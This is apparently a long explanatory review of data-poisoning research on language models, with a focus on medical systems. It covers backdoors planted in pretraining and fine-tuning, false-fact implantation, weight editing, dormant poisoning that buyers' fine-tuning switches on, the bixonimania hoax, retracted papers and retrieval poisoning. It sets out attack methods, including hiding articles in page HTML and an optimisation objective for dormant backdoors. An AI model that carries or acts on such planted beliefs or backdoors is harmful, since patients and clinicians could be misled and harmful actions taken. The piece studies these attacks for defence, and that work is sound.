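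The gap is wider in documents than in tokens. If the brand texts were as long as the comments in Graf and colleagues' filtering test (37.5 words, or about 50 tokens), 520,000 tokens would be about 10,000 comments. At the 0.13 per cent inclusion rate they estimated, a saboteur would have to try to plant comments on about eight million pages to get 10,000 into a training set.

A preference is much harder to plant than a made-up trigger, probably because the clean training data also affects it. Many documents that the attacker did not write discuss Boeing and Airbus, and training on them counteracts the planted text, whereas nothing in the clean data counteracts a made-up trigger. A false claim about aspirin would be hard to plant for the same reason. A false claim about two rarely prescribed drugs might be easier, because the training data may contain almost nothing else about taking them together.

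Neither study tested a claim that obscure. Souly and colleagues write that they explored only a narrow set of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. The evidence so far doesn't support the claim that 250 documents can change a model's answers on every subject, but it doesn't rule out that they could on some. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study is also small by commercial standards, so applying the number to a leading chatbot is an extrapolation, even for an attack that only makes the model produce gibberish.

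### Which false facts take hold

Some researchers implant false facts in models because controlling what a model treats as true could be useful for safety work. Their experiments are better evidence of which claims models come to accept than of how many web pages a saboteur needs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated a false fact as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open models, on the result. The planted documents totalled about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 per fact to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model.

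They did this for 24 false facts of varying plausibility. The easiest to plant concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data could contradict them. Others were false but believable accounts of recent events, such as a golfer turning down a rival league. A third group made technical claims that sound right until examined closely, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The hardest contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity instead of the inverse-square law.

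Getting a model to repeat a sentence is easy, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether an implanted fact also affected the model's answers on related tasks. They asked a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. In other tests, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to reason from first principles, or had a second model argue with it over four turns. Most of the implanted facts persisted, and some models defended them with supporting details from the training documents.

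The claims that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a passage. The probability that the original model gave each false claim before training predicted much of how well the claim took hold (*r*² was near 0.6 on most tests).

That is bad news for medicine, because a saboteur would want a false claim about a drug to be one a doctor might believe. One of the 24 facts was a false medical claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and passed its American regulatory review unanimously. In reality its approval was controversial and it later came off the market. In one example, when asked how regulators assess drugs for rare nerve diseases, the model offered Relyvrio as a success story and put its effect at "37%",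 a figure that sounds made up. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made such unprompted mentions less common.

Letting the model reason for longer didn't help much. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and allowed it up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In the cake example, the reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but the model still answered 450°F. A hospital therefore may not be able to rely on a model's reasoning to catch its errors.

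The number of different documents mattered less for plausible facts than for absurd ones. The researchers used fewer documents and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. For the more plausible facts, a much smaller set worked about as well. For one absurd fact, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 reduced how often the model affirmed the fact from 80 to 50 per cent. Documents of many kinds also worked better than paraphrases of a single description.

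Later work suggests that 40,000 documents is more than researchers need. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents per fact for its standard version. It also tests a smaller version, in which the model trains on 200 to 500 documents per fact with the fact stated in its prompt. This works better than a prompt alone, but the model abandons the false fact when someone argues with it.

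These numbers don't show how many web pages a saboteur would need to publish. False documents made up half of the data in the last training stage of Slocum and colleagues' model, and no later training contradicted them. Someone who controls a large part of a specialist model's fine-tuning data is in a comparable position.

### Does removing poison require full retraining?

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, ordinary instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference from the larger models, even though nobody had designed the tuning to do so. Their introduction nevertheless warns that mitigation "may require retraining models from scratch", and others write as if nothing else could work.

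Further training on clean text also weakens backdoors, though slowly in some cases. When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 more batches, the German backdoor worked less and less often. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not explain why. In one test, five poisoned batches near the end of a run of 143,000 still had some effect after nearly a thousand clean ones. Clean data had a stronger effect in fine-tuning, where 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated a backdoor that Llama 3.1 8B had learned at the start.

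Training aimed at the planted behaviour weakened the backdoor even faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut its success rate in the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought the rate in Pythia close to zero. The test favoured the defender, who knew what the attacker had planted. A developer who doesn't know this has to hope that general training happens to cover the planted behaviour.

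Some poison does survive general training. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts after two stages of post-training, but their backdoor for harmful requests did not survive. In a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and others, backdoors fine-tuned into Anthropic's models outlasted safety training, especially in the larger models. These findings all concern what chatbots write. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether text planted in pretraining can still make an AI agent carry out a harmful action after all its later training.

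The two main studies disagree about how much planted text it takes to change a model's beliefs. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias towards the planted answers after post-training, with about a million tokens per comparison. Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 million tokens about a single pair of brands at the highest rate, and ended with a shift of 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues used models of up to 7 billion parameters and different post-training data, and either difference might explain the gap.

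A low score after fine-tuning shows only that the model no longer favours the planted claim in the form the testers used. The claim may still be in the weights. A specialist can choose the claims that would cause the most harm in the field, test the model on them in several phrasings, and fine-tune it on correct material where it fails. Slocum and colleagues overwrote true facts with false ones, so the same method ought to work in reverse, although they did not test it as a repair.

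Retraining from scratch is the most thorough remedy only if the developer first finds the planted documents and removes them from the training set. Otherwise, the new model will learn from them too.

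## Are specialised models easier to corrupt than general ones?

It is usually harder for an outsider to get planted text into a specialised model than a general one, but less of it may be needed to corrupt the model. The developer can restrict the training data to journals and guidelines, which keeps out most of what a saboteur could post on the web. But the fine-tuning dataset is small, the field may have only a few texts on any one question, and the base model was usually trained on web text. The main experiments each attacked one kind of model, so they show how these weaknesses work but not which kind is easier to corrupt.

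### Small datasets and rare subjects

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a few bad examples to matter. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors planted during fine-tuning, observes that the success of earlier attacks tended to depend on a small number of poisoned examples, often under 1 per cent of the data. Souly and colleagues' 50 to 90 examples fit that pattern. In a medical set of 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, 50 would be 1 per cent, and one dishonest contributor could write them in a day. Most of these attacks planted a behaviour activated by a trigger, though, and planting a false belief may take more examples.

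An experiment with a DNA model suggests that the success of poisoning depends on the share of the data on one subject that is poisoned. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) describes an attack on Evo 2 7B, which continues DNA sequences much as an LLM continues text. The researchers fine-tuned the model on data in which some of the stretches around one protein's binding sites carried a 19-letter trigger, to make it write only the letter A after the trigger. The model's output shifted sharply towards A once they had poisoned 10 per cent of those stretches, and the backdoor did not activate without the trigger. Ten per cent of the documents on a popular subject would be a lot to plant, but on a subject with 20 documents it is only two.

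A fixed number of planted documents makes up a larger share of the material on a subject when fewer genuine documents cover it. Twenty planted documents would be 0.02 per cent of the documents on a drug with 100,000 genuine ones, but half of those on a pair of drugs with only 20. A general model trained on the same documents would have the same weakness, but a specialised system is more likely to be asked the question that triggers the false claim, because a hospital pharmacist may routinely ask about two rarely prescribed drugs and members of the public seldom do.

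Users of a specialised model may also be quicker to believe its answers. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, argue that clinicians short of time may miss small differences between an answer and the guidelines, and so trust the model too much. They also expect well-informed users to know that models make things up and to look for a second source. They did not test how clinicians behave.

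### Medical misinformation in The Pile

The best-known experiment on medical poisoning used a general training set, The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used. In the New York University study *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors.

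According to the technology news site TechSpot, the researchers picked 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which came up in about 4.5 per cent of The Pile's documents. In their first tests, they replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant material in one of the three fields with false articles written by GPT-3.5. The models then produced more misinformation on the targeted topics, and more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had left alone. The researchers then lowered the percentage to find where the effect would stop.

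The planted text made up 0.001 per cent of the whole dataset, but a much larger share of the text on the poisoned subject. If the 60 topics were equally common and never overlapped, each would take up about 0.075 per cent of The Pile (4.5 ÷ 60). The planted text would then be a little over 1 per cent of the text on a single topic. The smallest attack concerned vaccines, which people probably write about more than most of the other topics, so the true share may be lower.

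Press accounts give two different figures for the damage. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper as saying that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The quoted sentence does not make clear whether this means 4.8 percentage points or 4.8 per cent of the original rate. TechSpot reported that, at the same dose, over 7 per cent of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That is a total, not an increase, so it would include errors that a clean model makes too. The two figures may come from different models or tests, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable result. On either figure, the headline of Tangermann's article exaggerates in describing "the whole thing" as becoming compromised.

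The million tokens made up 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which cost $5 to generate. The researchers projected that poisoning Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This assumes that the amount of poison needed grows in proportion to the training set. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters instead. If the same is true of misinformation, 2,000 articles might be enough, but this remains untested.

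The price covers only the writing, and a real saboteur would also have to get the articles collected. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, describes one way to try. The researchers invented a study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, and showed how someone could hide such an article in a web page's HTML, where a crawler might pick it up but visitors would not see it. The text would still have to get through extraction and filtering.

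TechSpot adds that neither instruction tuning nor careful prompting repaired the poisoned models. But the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded from the larger models after tuning. The two teams measured different things, so both results could be right, but a medical developer would be unwise to rely on tuning to remove planted information.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

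The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the open benchmarks (five, according to TechSpot) that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models. A hospital choosing between them by score would have had no reason to prefer a clean one.

A medical model can be poisoned on one topic without a noticeable drop in its benchmark score. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, five of them about vaccines, and a clean model gets 60 per cent right. If the poison turned all five vaccine answers from right to wrong, the score would fall by half a percentage point. Nobody would notice, because the margin of error on such a score is about three points either way. Many medical benchmarks also ask the model to choose from a list of answers, and a model can pick the right option yet give bad advice when it has to write a paragraph.

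### False facts edited into the weights

Before Alber's study, Han and colleagues had put false medical facts into models by changing the weights directly, without poisoning any training data. Tampering with a published model this way requires a copy of the weights, which anyone can download if the model is open. The attacker then has to persuade others to use the altered copy. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an earlier demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which researchers edited the open model GPT-J to spread misinformation and put it on Hugging Face to show how people might be deceived.

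The method relies on the finding that certain layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table. A matrix of weights *W* turns an internal pattern *k*, which stands for a subject such as insulin, into another pattern *v*, which carries what the model associates with it, such as the treatment of high blood sugar:

*Wk* = *v*.

The attacker calculates a new matrix *W*′ for which *W*′*k* = *v*\*, where *v*\* encodes a false association, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar. Han and colleagues altered about 1.1 per cent of the weights this way, all in one layer, and tested 1,025 false biomedical facts.

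After an edit, the false completion became much more probable and the correct one less so, even when the researchers paraphrased the prompt. The false facts also appeared in free text. Once the researchers had edited GPT-J to treat nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a remedy for high blood sugar, the model repeated the error in answers to several different questions. Over the full set, the text the models wrote was significantly closer in meaning to the false statements than before. This shows that the models write in line with the false facts, but it is weaker evidence for the researchers' further claim that the models can reason with those facts.

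A harder test gave a more mixed result. Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements, each linked to a question from the American medical licensing exam, and edited them into Llama 3 8B. The edited model answered differently from the original on only 36 per cent of the questions.

The edits did not change the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a general test of language ability. Han and colleagues also point out that hospitals have a reason to use open models, because privacy rules make it difficult to send patient data to an outside company. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines keeps patient data in-house, but it has to trust whoever uploaded the model.

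### Base models that misbehave only after fine-tuning

A model's buyer can inherit a flaw that somebody else planted, and later training may make the flaw show up more often. In one set of runs in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a model with 4 billion parameters carried out the planted action 1.1 per cent of the time straight after pretraining, 16.2 per cent after fine-tuning and 12.5 per cent after two further stages. The final figure ranged from 1.9 to 22.4 per cent over three runs. An attacker who controls the base model can also choose where in the model to put the flaw. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) did this with models that control robots. The researchers first looked for the components that fine-tuning hardly changes, then trained a backdoor into those alone, with an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger.

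Dormant poisoning goes further, because the buyer's own fine-tuning switches the bad behaviour on. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, introduced the attack, and researchers extended it in 2026. The attacker starts with a clean open model and trains it further before publishing it. At each step, the attacker makes a copy, fine-tunes the copy briefly on general instructions as a buyer might, and measures how strongly it shows the planted behaviour. The attacker then adjusts the original so that the next copy will show more of it, while the original continues to behave normally. In symbols, the attacker looks for weights *θ* that make this sum small:

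*λ*₁ D(*θ*) + *λ*₂ A(ft(*θ*)) + *λ*₃ A(*θ* + *ε*).

D measures how far the published model's answers differ from an ordinary model's, and A is small when a model shows the planted behaviour. The function ft is the simulated fine-tuning, and *ε* is random noise added to the weights, which helps the attack work when buyers train differently. The three *λ*s set how much each goal counts.

In the main test, the planted behaviour was to insert the word "McDonald" into answers. The table shows the share of answers that contained the word after a buyer fine-tuned the model on various harmless datasets.

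| Buyer's fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (model as published) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Computer code | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Unpoisoned models stayed at or below 0.1 per cent throughout. Buyers set off the attack when they specialised the model, but not when they trained it on general instruction data. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to general instructions teaching a model to answer ordinary questions normally, which directly counteracts the planted habit in a way that training on mathematics or biomedicine does not. The result may also reflect how the attackers simulated the buyer, which was with a similar set of general instructions. In a separate test, the attack was generally weakest when the buyer used the same dataset as the simulation.

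The attack that Gloaguen and colleagues call remarkably robust was much weaker under some training settings. With the smaller model and biomedical data, the word appeared in 43.6 per cent of answers on average under the standard settings. That fell to 8.8 per cent when the buyer used LoRA, a popular method that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Doubling the learning rate cut the figure to 0.6 per cent, and dividing the rate by five cut it to 4.8 per cent. Still, the attacker has to publish the model only once, so the attack can be worthwhile even if it fails with most buyers.

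The published models were also not quite as good as clean ones. Poisoned Phi-2 scored 66.5 on a science benchmark, compared with 76.3 for the clean version. A buyer who had both versions might wonder why, but a buyer who finds the poisoned one under a new name has nothing to compare it with.

The first study tested models with up to 3 billion parameters. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) applied the attack to agents (models that act through software tools) with up to 8 billion parameters. They planted three kinds of harmful action in each of two language agents: cybercrime, disinformation and fraud. Before fine-tuning, the agents took the harmful action in at most 1 per cent of tests, and after fine-tuning on harmless data they took it in more than 97 per cent. Further training did not remove the poison.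 A chat model trained on mathematics, then biomedical questions, then code complied with 61.5 per cent of harmful requests after the first stage, 64.5 per cent after the second and 73.0 per cent after the third.

Steps other than fine-tuning can also set off a hidden behaviour. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that turn malicious when the user compresses them to run on cheaper hardware. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies the idea to image models. The attacker guesses what kind of task the buyer has in mind and gathers a small dataset to match. A medical team might well fine-tune a downloaded model and then compress it to fit on the hospital's own computers.

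Teams that build on open models need to test for safety again after fine-tuning, even if the base model passed. The tests should include questions well outside the fine-tuning task, because a model that answers biomedical questions correctly may still show planted behaviour when asked to write a letter to a patient. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, the planted behaviour appeared after a few hundred training steps, so an early check would have caught it.

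Lee and colleagues also built a defence that works during fine-tuning. It relies on the attacker's need to make the published model behave well. The buyer records the model's responses to 50 harmful requests before training, and the software then previews each training step and penalises those that would make the recorded responses less likely. This held harmful actions to at most 14.2 per cent in agents, and harmful answers to at most 2 per cent in chat models. It would probably do less against a false drug claim, because an innocent question can prompt one. These studies planted an advertising word, needless refusals, and harmful compliance or actions. It is still unknown whether a false medical belief can lie dormant in the same way.

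### Curators and narrow tasks

Expert curation is the best reason to think specialised models are safer. A person who spends a minute on each training example could check 10,000 in about 170 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. Nobody can do that for billions of web pages. A curator who knows the field would also catch many false claims that a general quality filter lets through.

Curators are less likely to catch a false claim when it is plausible and its source looks respectable. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, contains treatments that better evidence has since overturned. In a small library, a mistaken document may also be the only one on its subject.

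Narrow tasks also help by limiting the number of things that can go wrong. If a model only copies drug doses from doctors' notes into a form, its output is easy to check against the notes. A model that answers any question about medicine is harder to check. Medicine does have a large body of settled facts, though, and Alber and colleagues caught most of their poisoned models' harmful output by comparing it with a database of such facts. The maker of a general assistant can't list all the claims that would need checking.

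Claims about how far this applies to other professions rest mostly on argument rather than evidence. Han and colleagues suggest that their results could extend to finance and psychology, but they tested only medical facts. In law, a reader can look up a cited case and check whether it exists and says what the model claims. A slanted judgement about a company's prospects is harder to catch, because there may be no right answer to compare it with until investors have lost money.

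## What if the scientific literature itself is contaminated?

A specialised system that draws only on scholarly sources is only as reliable as those sources, and some contain false claims. In 2024 a Swedish researcher invented an eye disease and described it in blog posts and joke papers. Chatbots, and then a medical journal, treated it as real. Most falsehoods in the literature come from fraud or error unrelated to AI, but models still pick them up.

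### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how a chatbot can turn a loose mention of a condition into a full-blown disease. She knew that much training data comes from Common Crawl, so she set out to plant text for it to collect, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her invented disease, bixonimania, supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, quotes her as saying that she picked the name so any doctor would see through it, because nobody would call an eye condition a "mania".

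Her team began with two posts on the blogging site Medium, the first in March 2024. It then posted two preprints on Preprints.org, on 26 April and 6 May. The preprints' lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, does not exist, and his name translates roughly as "lying loser".

The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), claims that a program recognised the disease from photographs with 92 per cent accuracy, and calls this an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise, and names the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals". It reports a stronger effect in people with skin types Q and Z, though the scale runs from I to VI. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500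 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

Chatbots soon described the disease as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said excessive blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

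When Osmanovic Thunström described only pink eyelids to the chatbots, they suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

### Did the chatbots learn it or look it up?

Copilot almost certainly found the blog posts about bixonimania through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, although Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment as a lesson in how training data shape a model. To Vima dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024. According to the preprint server, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* arrived on 15 April and went online on 26 April. If both dates are right, Copilot can't have got the information from either preprint. The first blog post was about four weeks old when Copilot answered, and developers take months to train and release a new model, so the post was almost certainly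 not in the training data.

Some press accounts overlook the role of the blog posts. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, for example, reports that the chatbots repeated the claim within weeks of the two fake studies, but the blog posts alone were enough for Copilot, at least, to repeat it.

Another chatbot may later have used the first preprint. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that one tool said the disease affected one person in 90,000, the figure in that preprint's abstract. But the number could also have come from the first blog post, which was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

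The experiment also had no control group. Language models sometimes describe things that don't exist when a question implies that they do, and Copilot may have done this when it vaguely praised an "intriguing" condition. Gemini's answer is harder to explain this way, because nothing in the disease's name hints at blue light. A proper test would need several invented diseases, some described only in blog posts, some only in preprints and some nowhere. The models would be asked the same questions about each, with search on and off.

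Such a test could also show whether planted information is more effective when it looks like science. According to Qazinform, Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School told reporters that models are more likely to expand on false information when it resembles formal medical writing. If so, the preprints would be more dangerous than the blog posts, but Osmanovic Thunström's experiment wasn't designed to compare them.

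Bixonimania was an easy case in that nobody had used the word before. This made it a data void, a topic on which whoever publishes first supplies all the search results. A false claim about conjunctivitis would have had to compete with thousands of genuine documents.

The chatbots' answers have since changed. When *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, the AI search engine Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or a fringe idea. About a month later, Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore eyes, and none of them mentioned bixonimania. When asked about it directly, all three said it was not a real disease.

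Google attributes the earlier answers to older models, and OpenAI says its current models give safer health information. Both claims may be true, but a chatbot with search can now find news articles explaining the hoax. Testing whether the models have become better at spotting fakes would require an invented disease that nobody has exposed yet.

### How the joke became a citation

In November 2024, the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). The study's discussion section calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and gives a reference. The claim agreed with the study's own data, in which patients with worse dark circles spent more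 time at screens, and that may be why nobody looked at the reference more closely.

A false claim like this one loses its warning signs as it is repeated. The first preprint states several times that it is invented, but its abstract does not, so a person who reads only the abstract, or a program that stores only abstracts, finds what looks like an ordinary rare disease with a prevalence and a detection rate. The *Cureus* article repeats the claim in one serious sentence with a reference number, and a chatbot asked for evidence can then cite a peer-reviewed paper by real doctors. If a researcher uses that answer in a new paper, the claim gains another citation, and a later reader who counts the sources will find several that all go back to the same invented claim.

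It is unclear how far bixonimania went round this loop. Osmanovic Thunström says that the *Cureus* article made chatbots treat the disease as more real, but she does not compare their answers before and after its publication. She also suspects that academics increasingly take references from AI tools without reading the cited papers. It is unknown whether Banchhor and colleagues did this, and theirs is the only documented journal article that cites the hoax.

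### Paper mills, satire and garbled phrases

Paper mills are businesses that fabricate research articles and sell places on the author list. Their customers need a publication to get a job or a promotion and aren't trying to influence AI, but a model trains on the fabricated articles as it would on any others.

Typical signs of a milled paper include rigged peer review, references that don't support the text, and images reused from elsewhere. The journal *Skin Research and Technology* found the first two, along with physiologically implausible measurements, in a 2023 paper on acne and insulin resistance (*RETRACTION*, 2026). *BioMed Research International* found images that appeared to be duplicated, one stretched and another mirrored, in a 2021 paper on melanoma (*RETRACTION*, 2026). Neither retraction notice attributes the paper to a mill, and a mill's involvement is often hard to prove.

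Satire can also enter the literature without AI. In 2025 the journal *Medicine* published a case report on a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that tracks withdrawn research, reported that sleuths believed its images came from a 2015 satirical paper about a condition with the same name. The journal retracted the case report a week later, along with five others that shared authors with it. Nobody had cited any of the six, so the satire had not spread further through citations.

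Some errors enter the literature by accident. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. The phrase seems to have originated when software digitising papers from the 1950s read straight across two columns. It later appeared in about twenty published papers, in some of them probably because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look almost the same. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and others at Queensland University of Technology gave language models passages from the old papers to complete. GPT-3 and later models, including GPT-4o, supplied the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. This is better evidence than the bixonimania answers that models learned the error from training data, because the older models serve as a rough control.

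### Retracted papers in AI answers

A journal that retracts a paper usually leaves it online with a warning, but copies made earlier lack it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) points out that an archived copy, or a Wikipedia page that relies on the retracted paper, can mislead scholars. Scholars can now also miss the warning when they use AI tools.

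*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on retracted work 74 times, Grok 3 53 times, and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT was also the best of the three at identifying the article behind a question, so DeepSeek may have used retracted work so rarely because it didn't find the papers, rather than because it recognised the retractions.

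*Dead Science Walking* (2026), which is about AI systems that carry out research, cites an experiment by Mike Thelwall and others on 217 papers that were retracted or otherwise in doubt. They had ChatGPT-4o-mini write 30 reports on the quality of each paper. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or any concern about reliability.

A model that doesn't mention a retraction may still have information about it that a better prompt could bring out. But asking outright doesn't seem to be enough. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* describes a test of nine free AI tools on five research tasks, some of which asked directly about retraction. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of 15 retracted articles correctly.

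Three of the nine tools, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, are marketed for scientific work, but none of the three produced a fully correct set of answers. Consensus also gave conflicting answers to about a quarter of repeated queries. A tool built to search papers thoroughly may also return more retracted ones unless it checks their status. Companies have since released newer models than the ones in these studies, but a tool can check papers against a list of retractions without a better model.

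*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for how well an AI system avoids withdrawn work:

*R*ₐ = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all citations that support a claim).

If an answer has no supporting citations, the divisor is set to 1. An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.95. An answer about two rarely prescribed drugs might have only four, and if two of those were retracted it would score 0.5. The paper warns that high scores on ordinary questions give little reassurance, because retracted work clusters in disputed and fraud-prone areas. The score also falls only if a cited paper has been retracted, so an answer that cited the *Cureus* article in 2025 would not have been penalised.

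### How long does a correction take?

Preprint servers screen submissions but don't check whether the findings are true. Preprints.org took ten days to approve the first bixonimania paper, presumably without anyone reading as far as the results. The server marks every preprint's page as not peer-reviewed. It withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature*'s article, and its *Withdrawn* notice gives fabricated content as the reason. *Cureus* had retracted a paper shortly before. Its *Retraction* notice (2026) gives the reason as three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and adds that the authors disagree with the decision.

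| Paper | Published | Withdrawn or retracted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second bixonimania preprint | 6 May 2024 | 10 April 2026 | 23 months |
| *Cureus* article on dark circles | 27 November 2024 | 30 March 2026 | 16 months |
| Acne and insulin resistance | 24 October 2023 | 24 April 2026 | 30 months |
| Melanoma | 27 December 2021 | 13 January 2026 | 48 months |

Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay, but any of these papers could have entered several generations of training data before a warning existed. Journals and servers can act quickly once reporters take an interest, as *Medicine* did, but an inconspicuous false claim about a drug dose might never attract reporters' attention.

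How long a retraction then takes to reach an AI system depends on how the system is built. Retraction Watch and Crossref, the organisation where publishers register their articles, both keep records of retractions. A hospital with its own document store can check every paper against these records each night and remove the retracted ones the next morning. An assistant with live search can pick up a retraction notice once the search engine has revisited the page, though it may still find an unmarked copy elsewhere. The bixonimania preprints, for example, carry a licence that lets anyone republish them.

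A model already trained on the paper doesn't change until someone retrains it, and even then the retraction notice may not help much. Journals publish retraction notices as separate documents, and the one in *Cureus* never names bixonimania, so a medical model trained only on journal articles could learn both the claim and its retraction without connecting them. The plainest statements that the disease is a hoax are in newspapers and magazines, which the developer of such a model has deliberately left out.

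## How can planted documents mislead a model that searches as it answers?

Planted documents can mislead a model that searches as it answers if the search selects them and the model accepts their claims. In laboratory tests, five planted texts in a collection of millions were usually enough to change the answer to a chosen question, and later attacks needed only one. In most of those tests, though, the attacker knew the question and could freely add documents to the collection. When researchers used real search results, success rates were lower, but about 13 planted words on one popular page still got a made-up product or business into more than a fifth of the resulting reports.

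### How a retrieval system picks its documents

Before anyone asks a question, the retrieval software splits its documents into passages and runs each one through an encoder, a model that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers). Developers train the encoder to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector *q* as well and compares it with the vector *t* of every passage. A common measure is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

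score = *q*₁*t*₁ + *q*₂*t*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*t*ₙ.

The *k* passages with the highest scores, often five, go into the model's input. The score measures how close a passage is to the question, and a false passage can be just as close as a true one.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning, but this example uses only two. The first measures how much a text is about drug A, and the second how much it is about drug B. A pharmacist asks whether a patient can take both drugs, so the question's vector is (1, 1).

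| Document | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four planted pages calling the combination safe | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 each |
| Review article on the interaction | (0.9, 0.8) | 1.7 |
| Guideline that mentions the interaction | (0.7, 0.8) | 1.5 |
| Leaflet for drug A | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.1 |
| Leaflet for drug B | (0.1, 1.0) | 1.1 |
| Trial of drug A | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.0 |

Without the planted pages, the five best matches are the five genuine documents, two of which describe the interaction. With the planted pages, the model gets four false documents and the review. Another million documents on other subjects would give no protection, because they would all score near zero. More genuine documents about the same two drugs would help. If there were 200 of them and 50 scored above 1.8, no planted page would make the top five.

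For many questions, a search finds few relevant documents. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. For most of the questions, fewer than three passages were relevant.

### Five planted texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the experiment that set the pattern for later work, started from two conditions that a planted text has to meet. The text must score high enough for the software to retrieve it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. These conditions can conflict, because a text that merely repeats the question scores very high but contains no claim. The researchers therefore combined the wording of the question with a short false passage written by GPT-4.

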